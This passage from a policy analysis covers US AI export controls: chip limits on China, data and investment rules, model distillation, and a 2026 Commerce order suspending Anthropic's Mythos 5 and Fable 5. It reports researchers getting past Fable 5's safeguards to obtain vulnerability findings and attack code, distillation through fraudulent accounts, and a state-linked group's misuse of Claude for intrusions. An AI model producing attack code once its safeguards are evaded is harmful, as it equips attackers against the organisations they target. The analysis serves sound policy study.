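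By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

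Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and announced no breakthrough on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips, which he would withhold, from less advanced ones that American companies could keep selling. The summit left the January rule in place, so exporters can still apply for licences, though Nvidia has no current plans to ship.

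The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba four days after the summit, even though it had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba itself. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Chips would then face controls similar to those on arms sales, which are the source of the D:5 list.

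### The headquarters test

Since November 2023, the headquarters test has required a licence for advanced chips bound for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the data centre is.

In 2025 BIS accidentally cast doubt on whether the test still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations and made it part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement in May 2025, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one had lapsed too, and whether a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could now buy chips without a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the rollback.

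The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the 2023 requirement still applied and that the policy of non-enforcement had never covered companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau. It let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but exporters that had misjudged the rule might still face penalties.

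The headquarters test has an advantage over the Diffusion Rule's tiers because BIS can refuse chips to ByteDance in Malaysia without deciding whether the Malaysian government is unwilling or unable to control them. Detaining an oil tanker for a missing certificate also avoids judging a government, but the tanker's owner could obtain the certificate. A Lebanese company with a data centre in Paris faces a presumption of denial however good its security is, because its head office is in Lebanon.

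BIS's November 2026 rule extends the test for buying chips to renting them. It covers overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

### Whether denial has slowed China

Chinese models are not far behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, made by Amazon, was about six months behind, though Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months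 behind on cyber* (October 2026), published a week before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

The real gap is wider than three months, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The short lag after four years of controls is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks. China has also been able to get around the controls. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get about two fifths of its advanced computing power this way, nearly a third by renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Some Chinese developers have also trained their models on the answers of American models, which takes less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

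Benchmarks also do not measure how much AI a country can run. A laboratory needs computing power to train its best model, and more for every user and automated agent that runs it. A country could be three months behind on test scores and much further behind in how much AI it can use at once. When BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, China and all other countries outside the United States and the top tier together had less than a quarter of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

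Investors seemed to think the controls had some effect. The day after BIS restricted renting, shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent respectively, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt companies that train models and help those that make chips in China.

The rise in SMIC's shares reflects the main argument against denial, that it gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a home market without Nvidia. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34 to 21 per cent in a year, according to The Korea Times. A domestic supplier's share rises automatically when its main competitor's government stops exports, so this gain is less impressive than it looks. Still, Kyle Chan, a specialist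 in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, sees real progress towards a domestic supply chain since 2022.

Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens both the case for selling chips to China and the case for denying them. Supporters of sales argue that they would keep China dependent on American technology, but Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before Washington licensed the H200, and it then limited imports to protect its own industry. The shortage that followed is also hard to credit to American policy, because Beijing was keeping 600,000 licensed H200s out of the mainland in a Hong Kong warehouse, more than the large internet companies had received.

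China's companies and its government evidently want different things. To meet the companies' demand, American exporters sought licences for 3.4 million chips in six months, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet an adequate substitute. Denying chips to China has probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive there, but it has not kept Chinese developers from building models close to the best public American ones.

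### China's intentions

The American case for denial rests mostly on military use. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued at a congressional hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The university's purchase in October makes his claim more plausible, though the purchase alone does not show how the chips are being used.

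In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. China denies sponsoring such attacks. If Anthropic is right, the episode is good evidence of hostile intent, but it does little to support the case for chip controls, because the hackers used an American model over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own.

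Other evidence suggests some caution among Chinese developers. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. But the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so the new one is still much better at hacking. Moonshot also published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can train the model further on the missing material. And one company's choice is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

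A more official sign came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the government has agreed to a dialogue with the United States on AI risks, one of eight results it announced from the September summit in Washington.

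These signs are compatible, because a government can want AI for its army and also fear losing control of it. China seems able to act on loss of control, and possibly willing. The label "unwilling" fits poorly for military use, since China has broken no promise to keep AI out of its armed forces and the United States has made no such promise. In that area, Washington is denying a rival an advantage. That may be a good reason for controls, but it differs from punishing a state for breaking a rule, and D:5 applies the same label to both.

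### China's account of the controls

The Chinese government describes the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings outside the United States, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint about the effect on Chinese companies' trade with other countries, and that it threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation.

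The charge of long-arm jurisdiction accurately describes the headquarters test, which lets BIS block a sale in Malaysia between two non-American companies. The charge about national security is partly persuasive. If H200s endanger American security, a 25 per cent tariff does not make them safe, and their approval soon after a truce over minerals looks like part of a trade. However, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that Washington had taken security-related export controls "off the table" in trade talks.

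China's own conduct weakens its complaint. It banned mineral exports to put pressure on the United States, and it limits imports of the chips it accuses Washington of withholding. In the remarks that Xinhua and Global Times carried, neither ministry answered the claim that the chips would help China's army. If the consultation the ministries want takes place, American negotiators could offer more licences or a higher performance limit, but they could not point to a standard of conduct on AI that would take China out of D:5, because the State Department's embargo list contains none.

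## Limits on sharing data and know-how

The United States restricts fewer countries under its controls on information than under its controls on chips, and in principle it chooses them based on their governments' conduct. The main example is the Justice Department's data security rule, in force since 8 April 2025, which limits foreign access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The department was mostly concerned about blackmail, espionage and the tracking of soldiers. AI adds to the danger because software can search a large dataset for people worth targeting.

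### The six countries of concern

*Determination of countries of concern*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. To add a country, the Attorney General must find both that its government has shown "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American security or the safety of Americans, and that it poses a significant risk of exploiting the data. The Secretaries of State and Commerce must agree.

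This is a better test of hostile intent than an arms embargo. Haiti and the Central African Republic are in D:5 but not on this list, presumably because neither has a record of spying on Americans. But the test covers hostile behaviour in general, so a government could be listed without ever having misused AI.

It is less clear how a country gets off the list. *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) commits the Department of Justice to consulting other agencies and the public before changing the list, which BIS did not have to do when it moved Venezuela between Country Groups. The document does not specify how long a government would have to behave well before its country was removed. The United States recognised a new Venezuelan head of state in March 2026, but Venezuela was still on the list in mid-July.

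One commenter on the draft called the rule discriminatory, claimed that it broke the UN Charter and world trade rules, and reserved the right to take countermeasures. The department answered that it had judged the governments' conduct, and cited break-ins to American telephone networks by Chinese-linked hackers. That answer is good for China but harder to assess for Cuba, because the regulation makes a single finding for all six governments and the new incidents in the department's reply all concern China.

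### A clinic and its software supplier

The rule applies once a dataset is large enough to count as "bulk". The thresholds come from the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, a fact sheet:

| Data about Americans | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
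| Biometrics, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

Companies add up their transfers over twelve months to determine whether they reach the minimum. Encrypting data or removing names from it does not exempt it. There is no minimum for data about government staff and sensitive government sites.

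Suppose an American clinic holds the health records of 12,000 patients and wants a software company in Singapore to maintain its database. The records are over the threshold, so the clinic has to find out who owns the software company. If a Chinese company owns half of it, it is a "covered person" and the rule applies. If the Chinese share is 49 per cent, the rule usually does not apply, though the department can still designate a company by name. The test applies separately at each link in a chain of ownership, so if the Chinese state owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is covered even though the state's indirect share is only 25 per cent.

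A contract to maintain a database is a vendor agreement, which the department restricts. The clinic can sign it if it meets federal security requirements, including access controls and encryption. Selling the records to the same supplier would be illegal. The maintenance contract would also be illegal if the database also held the genomes of 150 patients.

The clinic could sell the health records to an independent German company, but only under a contract that forbids resale to the six countries or to covered persons. The clinic would have to report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. These rules let the department deal with leaks through third countries without judging whether Germany is unwilling or unable to stop them. Their weakness is that the clinic may never find out about a resale.

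In one of the department's examples, the American subsidiary of a company based in a listed country trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can repeat those records when a user asks the right questions. If the subsidiary knowingly sells its parent a subscription, it has made a prohibited sale of data, even without handing over a file. In this example, the department treats access to a model as access to whatever a user can extract from it, but only where that is personal data.

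### Deemed exports

Export law also covers sharing controlled technology or source code with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a company in California shows either to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, BIS treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". BIS determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and exempts people who have permanent residence or asylum in the United States.

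The deemed export rule restricts less AI know-how than its breadth suggests. A licence is generally needed only for technology on the control list, and most of what makes one model better than another, such as a training recipe or a way of cleaning data, is not on it. Export controls also do not cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish. BIS left deemed exports out of the main licence requirement in its 2022 and 2023 chip rules. Unless some other control applied, an American company could therefore employ a Chinese engineer to design a chip that it could not ship to China.

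Since October 2022, BIS has also required Americans to get a licence before using their knowledge to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This rule is easier to defend than a restriction on foreigners, because governments commonly regulate what their own citizens do for a foreign power.

### Investment and the advice that comes with it

A venture investor often brings a young company recruits, introductions and management advice as well as money. An American executive order of August 2023 aimed to control the "intangible benefits" of this kind that reach China with American investment, according to Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department Issues Long-Awaited Proposed Rule On Outbound Investment Screening* (2024). The Treasury's resulting rule, in force since January 2025, treats managerial help as a way of transferring technology, but it regulates only the investment, so it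 doesn't cover a consultant who takes a fee and no shares. It also doesn't cover many passive investments, such as purchases of listed shares, because these investors rarely help run the company.

The current rule bars Americans from investing in a Chinese developer whose AI system is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or took more than 10^25 operations to train. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. If training took between 10^23 operations and the applicable limit, the investor may proceed but must notify the Treasury.

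A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 3.96 × 10^17 operations a second:

10^23 ÷ (3.96 × 10^17) ≈ 253,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

10^25 ÷ (3.96 × 10^17) ≈ 25.3 million seconds ≈ 292 days

A modest company could therefore cross the lower line in a long weekend, while the upper one takes serious money.

Fixed thresholds also become less restrictive as training methods improve. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. At the central figure, the requirement falls about twentyfold in three years (36 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 4.3 halvings). A system that once needed 10^25 operations would then need about 5 × 10^23, and an investment that the rule once prohibited would require only a notice.

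In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to scrap the thresholds and prohibit covered investments in any company from a listed country that develops any AI system. It argues that no single measure identifies advanced models any more, because developers also improve them with synthetic data and new methods of further training, as National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* explains. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) adds that a company would count as a developer even if it only built a product on somebody else's model. The rule would therefore treat a Chinese start-up selling a customer-service tool like a laboratory training models for the army. The Treasury's premise is sound, but it could have responded less drastically by lowering its thresholds or keeping the test of military use.

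Congress had already widened the list of countries, which under the original rule included only China, with Hong Kong and Macau. In December 2025 the COINS Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuela under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The additions may change little, because sanctions already keep most American investors out of those countries.

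The wording on Venezuela matters more because it ties the listing to a ruler. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026), the Treasury notes in its proposal that Maduro's regime no longer exists and leaves out the government of Delcy Rodríguez, whom Washington recognised in March 2026. The investment list would therefore no longer apply to Venezuela, while the Justice Department's data list still included it four months after the recognition, and neither position depends on anything Venezuela has done with AI.

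Enforcement has been light so far. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports about 100 notifications since January 2025 and one penalty. The Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's investment of about $92,000 in Chinese AI.

The data and investment lists come much closer than D:5 to being a list of unwilling states, and they can be short because the rules follow ownership and resale across borders. But they have no lesser category for a country that leaks through carelessness, and they include no help for one that wants to improve. There are also no published steps a listed government can take to get off them. Both lists mainly affect China, because sanctions already isolate most of the other listed countries.

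### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model doesn't become a copy, and its developer never sees the stronger model's weights. But good answers, especially worked solutions to hard problems, are expensive to produce from scratch, and distillation provides them for the price of a subscription.

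Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Kembery describes a related case, Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Phi models matched or beat some models with about twice as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The dispute with China is over distillation without permission.

In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also generate. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about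 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Both American companies sell products that compete with the Chinese models, and the evidence comes largely from their own records. Their moral position is also weaker than they suggest, since they trained their own models on a great deal of writing without the authors' permission. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific, and fraudulent accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. This evidence shows what the Chinese companies did, but not whether their government ordered it. Beijing could perhaps stop the practice, but it has little reason to, just as the fishing states had little reason to restrain their own fleets.

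The White House's first response was mostly coordination. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with developers, help them agree on defences and explore ways to hold the offenders accountable. The administration is also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Holland & Knight. Disclosure might reduce demand for distilled models but would not prevent distillation.

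The rules on data and investment do little to stop a company from extracting a model's abilities. The data rule would apply if a Chinese company extracted health records from Claude, but not if it extracted programming skill. The investment rule does not stop a company that needs only a subscription. Developers can close suspicious accounts, limit how much of a model's reasoning users see, and share warnings with one another. But each measure inconveniences honest customers, and a determined buyer can still get access through a reseller.

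### Whether know-how can be held back

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international halt to advanced AI research, a much stricter regime than any of these rules. One difficulty is that the secrets are often small enough for an engineer to remember and explain at a new job, as with a better training method, whereas chips are hard to smuggle by the thousand.

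The experiments can also be small. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No plausible limit on chips would stop this kind of research. The Diffusion Rule, for example, would have let a single buyer in the middle tier import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

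Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale. A laboratory short of chips may therefore read about a method and still be unable to tell whether it is worth using, so chip controls make leaked know-how less useful. The relevant skills are also scarce. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor if they were willing to accept the intrusion. Monitoring researchers will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because software is far easier to copy than human expertise.

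Open publication is the larger gap. The data rule exempts public datasets, and export controls exempt published research. Both exemptions are sensible, because a rule that kept a published paper from Chinese readers alone would be unenforceable. The nearest American precedent for going further is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But AI has a large commercial industry and thousands of academics publishing openly, which nuclear weapon design never had. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, so American secrecy rules could not withdraw them.

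Secrecy can probably protect a temporary lead. Scher suggests that if the leading laboratories stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind. A few months are useful if a developer uses them to fix a dangerous flaw or warn the owners of vulnerable software, but they are not enough to keep a capability from a determined country for good.

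### Nationality as a guide to intent

Most rules on know-how use nationality as the first test of who may receive it. One objection is that a passport reveals little about what its holder intends. The Justice Department's own examples of Chinese espionage support this. They include an American telecommunications employee who gathered information for Chinese intelligence and a former New York State official charged with acting as a Chinese agent. The department describes the employee as a US person, so a test based on foreign nationality would have missed that case.

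The department replies that its definition of a covered person "follows risk, not race, nationality, or ethnicity". The data rule largely fits that description. A Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for an independent German company is not covered. A Canadian contractor is covered if the employer is an Australian company that a Chinese company controls, even if the ultimate owner is Japanese. When a commenter asked the department to exempt ethical and compliant people, it refused, because a listed government can force them to hand over data however trustworthy they are. The risk of coercion is a better reason for restrictions than suspicion of individuals, and it applies most strongly to people who live in a listed country or work for its companies.

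The deemed-export and investment rules are cruder than the data rule. The data rule treats a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California as a US person, while the deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with the same engineer as an export to China. The Treasury's current definition for the investment rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Person of a country of concern*, also goes by citizenship or permanent residence. If the engineer moves to Berlin and founds an AI company with a Chinese friend, the investment rule counts the company as Chinese, even if neither founder plans to return to China. Defenders could answer that Beijing can put pressure on relatives at home, and that employers can check someone's nationality but have no way to check their motives. Both points are fair, but they are better reasons to look more closely at the person than to refuse automatically.

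Restricting access by nationality can also send know-how to the country the restriction is aimed at. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom officials suspected of being a communist. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. The risk is at least as great in AI, because American laboratories depend heavily on researchers born abroad. It grows when a restriction covers every foreign national, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did.

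## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Unlike the chip, data and investment rules, the order the Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026 did not distinguish between countries. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The same requirement applied to use by a British government tester, a Canadian hospital, a Chinese intelligence officer and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

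Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for the general public, has filters that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

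### An "is-informed" letter

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which officials send to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. It does not publish the letters, including this one.

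Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Although the second power is tied to listed countries, Lutnick used it to restrict all foreign persons worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

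The order also applied export law in a new way, to the use of a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. When someone in Toronto asks Claude a question, only text crosses the border. The weights stay where they are, so even the Diffusion Rule's control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

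*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless considers the legal basis plausible. Some of a model's outputs, such as working attack code, could count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. But most requests to a model are harmless, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government had to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs, which Anthropic disputed.

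### The government's reasons

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case produced code that demonstrated an attack. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the finding was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused.

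Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including one from Moonshot, and reported that they could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied allies something a Chinese company was already supplying. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend, though it also says the Commerce Department's testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

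There may have been a second reason for the order. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. This fear would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable. It would also explain why Lutnick invoked a rule about military intelligence.

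A defender of the order could add that a ban on Chinese users alone would have been easy to evade. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, and knowing that an account was opened in Singapore says little about who is using it. Physical goods can be diverted in the same way, but they pass through customs, and access to a model doesn't. But if a company can't tell who its users are, any rule based on nationality will either be easy to evade or require cutting off everyone.

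Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the government issued the order because it judged the models risky or because it was quarrelling with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

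### How the department withdrew the order

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were expected to benefit, and that the administration had not explained in any detail how it chose them. The department thus first distinguished between organisations, and it still left allied governments out. The French government's cyber agency, for example, could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at an approved American company could.

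Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, writing that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* says the agreements behind the reversal remain largely a mystery. Lutnick had publicly described a broader aim than fixing a filter, saying that the government worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports.

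Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The licence requirement had ended, but foreign agencies were still waiting for a decision on access, which no published rule governed.

### The reaction of allied governments

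Ten days before the order, Anthropic had begun offering an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to many more organisations abroad. The Australian and Canadian governments confirmed that they were included. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* says the other countries reportedly included France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, and that NATO and the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, were also due to get access. Anthropic said the June order did not affect its other models, so agencies already using Mythos Preview presumably kept it, and the immediate loss to their defences was smaller than the political shock.

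European politicians mostly concluded that they should depend less on the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign* (Nolan, 2026) reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called AI capability the central question for national defence.

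At the G7 summit in Evian that week, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on deploying advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National (2026) reports that these partners could be countries or companies, and supporters argued that sharing models would help the G7 defend itself against rivals such as China. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further, saying the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". The two positions conflict, because a trusted-partner scheme requires deciding whom to exclude.

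An order that treats allies and adversaries alike also gives allies a reason to buy elsewhere. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers were already turning to other suppliers, and that open models appeal to them partly because no government can suddenly ban their use. The history of satellite navigation supports this concern. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

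### Access to models as cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, turn the allies' complaint into a security argument in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Attackers can now use AI to find and exploit flaws cheaply, but defenders with an equally good model can find the same flaws first and repair them. Cutting off a foreign country's access stops its law-abiding defenders but not the people attacking it, who can use open-weight models or buy access under false names. This leaves the country more exposed than if nobody had the technology.

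The evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper is good. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried models on a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. K3.1 Pro has since given attackers a better free option.

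There is also some evidence that access helps defenders. Some of the organisations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. However, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published how severe the 129,000 flaws were or how many have been fixed, which limits what the total shows.

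That gap matters most for weakly defended states. Anthropic expects checking and repair to become the bottleneck, since people who know a system still have to confirm each flaw and approve the fix. A ministry with three security engineers could run Mythos for a week and find more flaws than it can repair in a year, and the list of those flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it. For such a state, access to a model without trained staff may add little protection. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They conclude that spending money on fixing these almost certainly protects a poor state better than spending it on training its own model. But this isn't a reason to deny the state access to someone else's model, which costs far less than training one.

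They recommend that dependent states keep a fallback by storing the weights of an open model and owning enough hardware to run it. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A donor could pay for the hardware or the engineers. The fallback would not replace the best closed models, but a foreign government could not switch it off overnight.

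The cyber-defence argument therefore supports giving allied agencies early access and makes a blanket denial hard to justify. It is a weaker case for access everywhere, because attackers can use the same model to find flaws just as well as defenders can. A government that spies on its neighbours also has a cyber-defence agency, which may work alongside its spies.

### The case for a statutory process

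Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to stop a release, based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism. The company did not object to such a power, but complained that the department had acted without a transparent process or clear technical grounds. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that, without legislation, officials can regulate AI companies only by improvising with export controls and similar tools.

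The department could argue in its defence that it had to act quickly. Anthropic and several testers, including the American and British governments, had examined Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, yet officials learned of the bypass within three days of the release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June encourages voluntary testing before release, but more testing would not have removed the need for an emergency power. A statute could provide one that expires unless officials publish their reasons, and could require them to consider exempting allies before using it.

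Such a law would need a test of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

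### Who has the most capable models now

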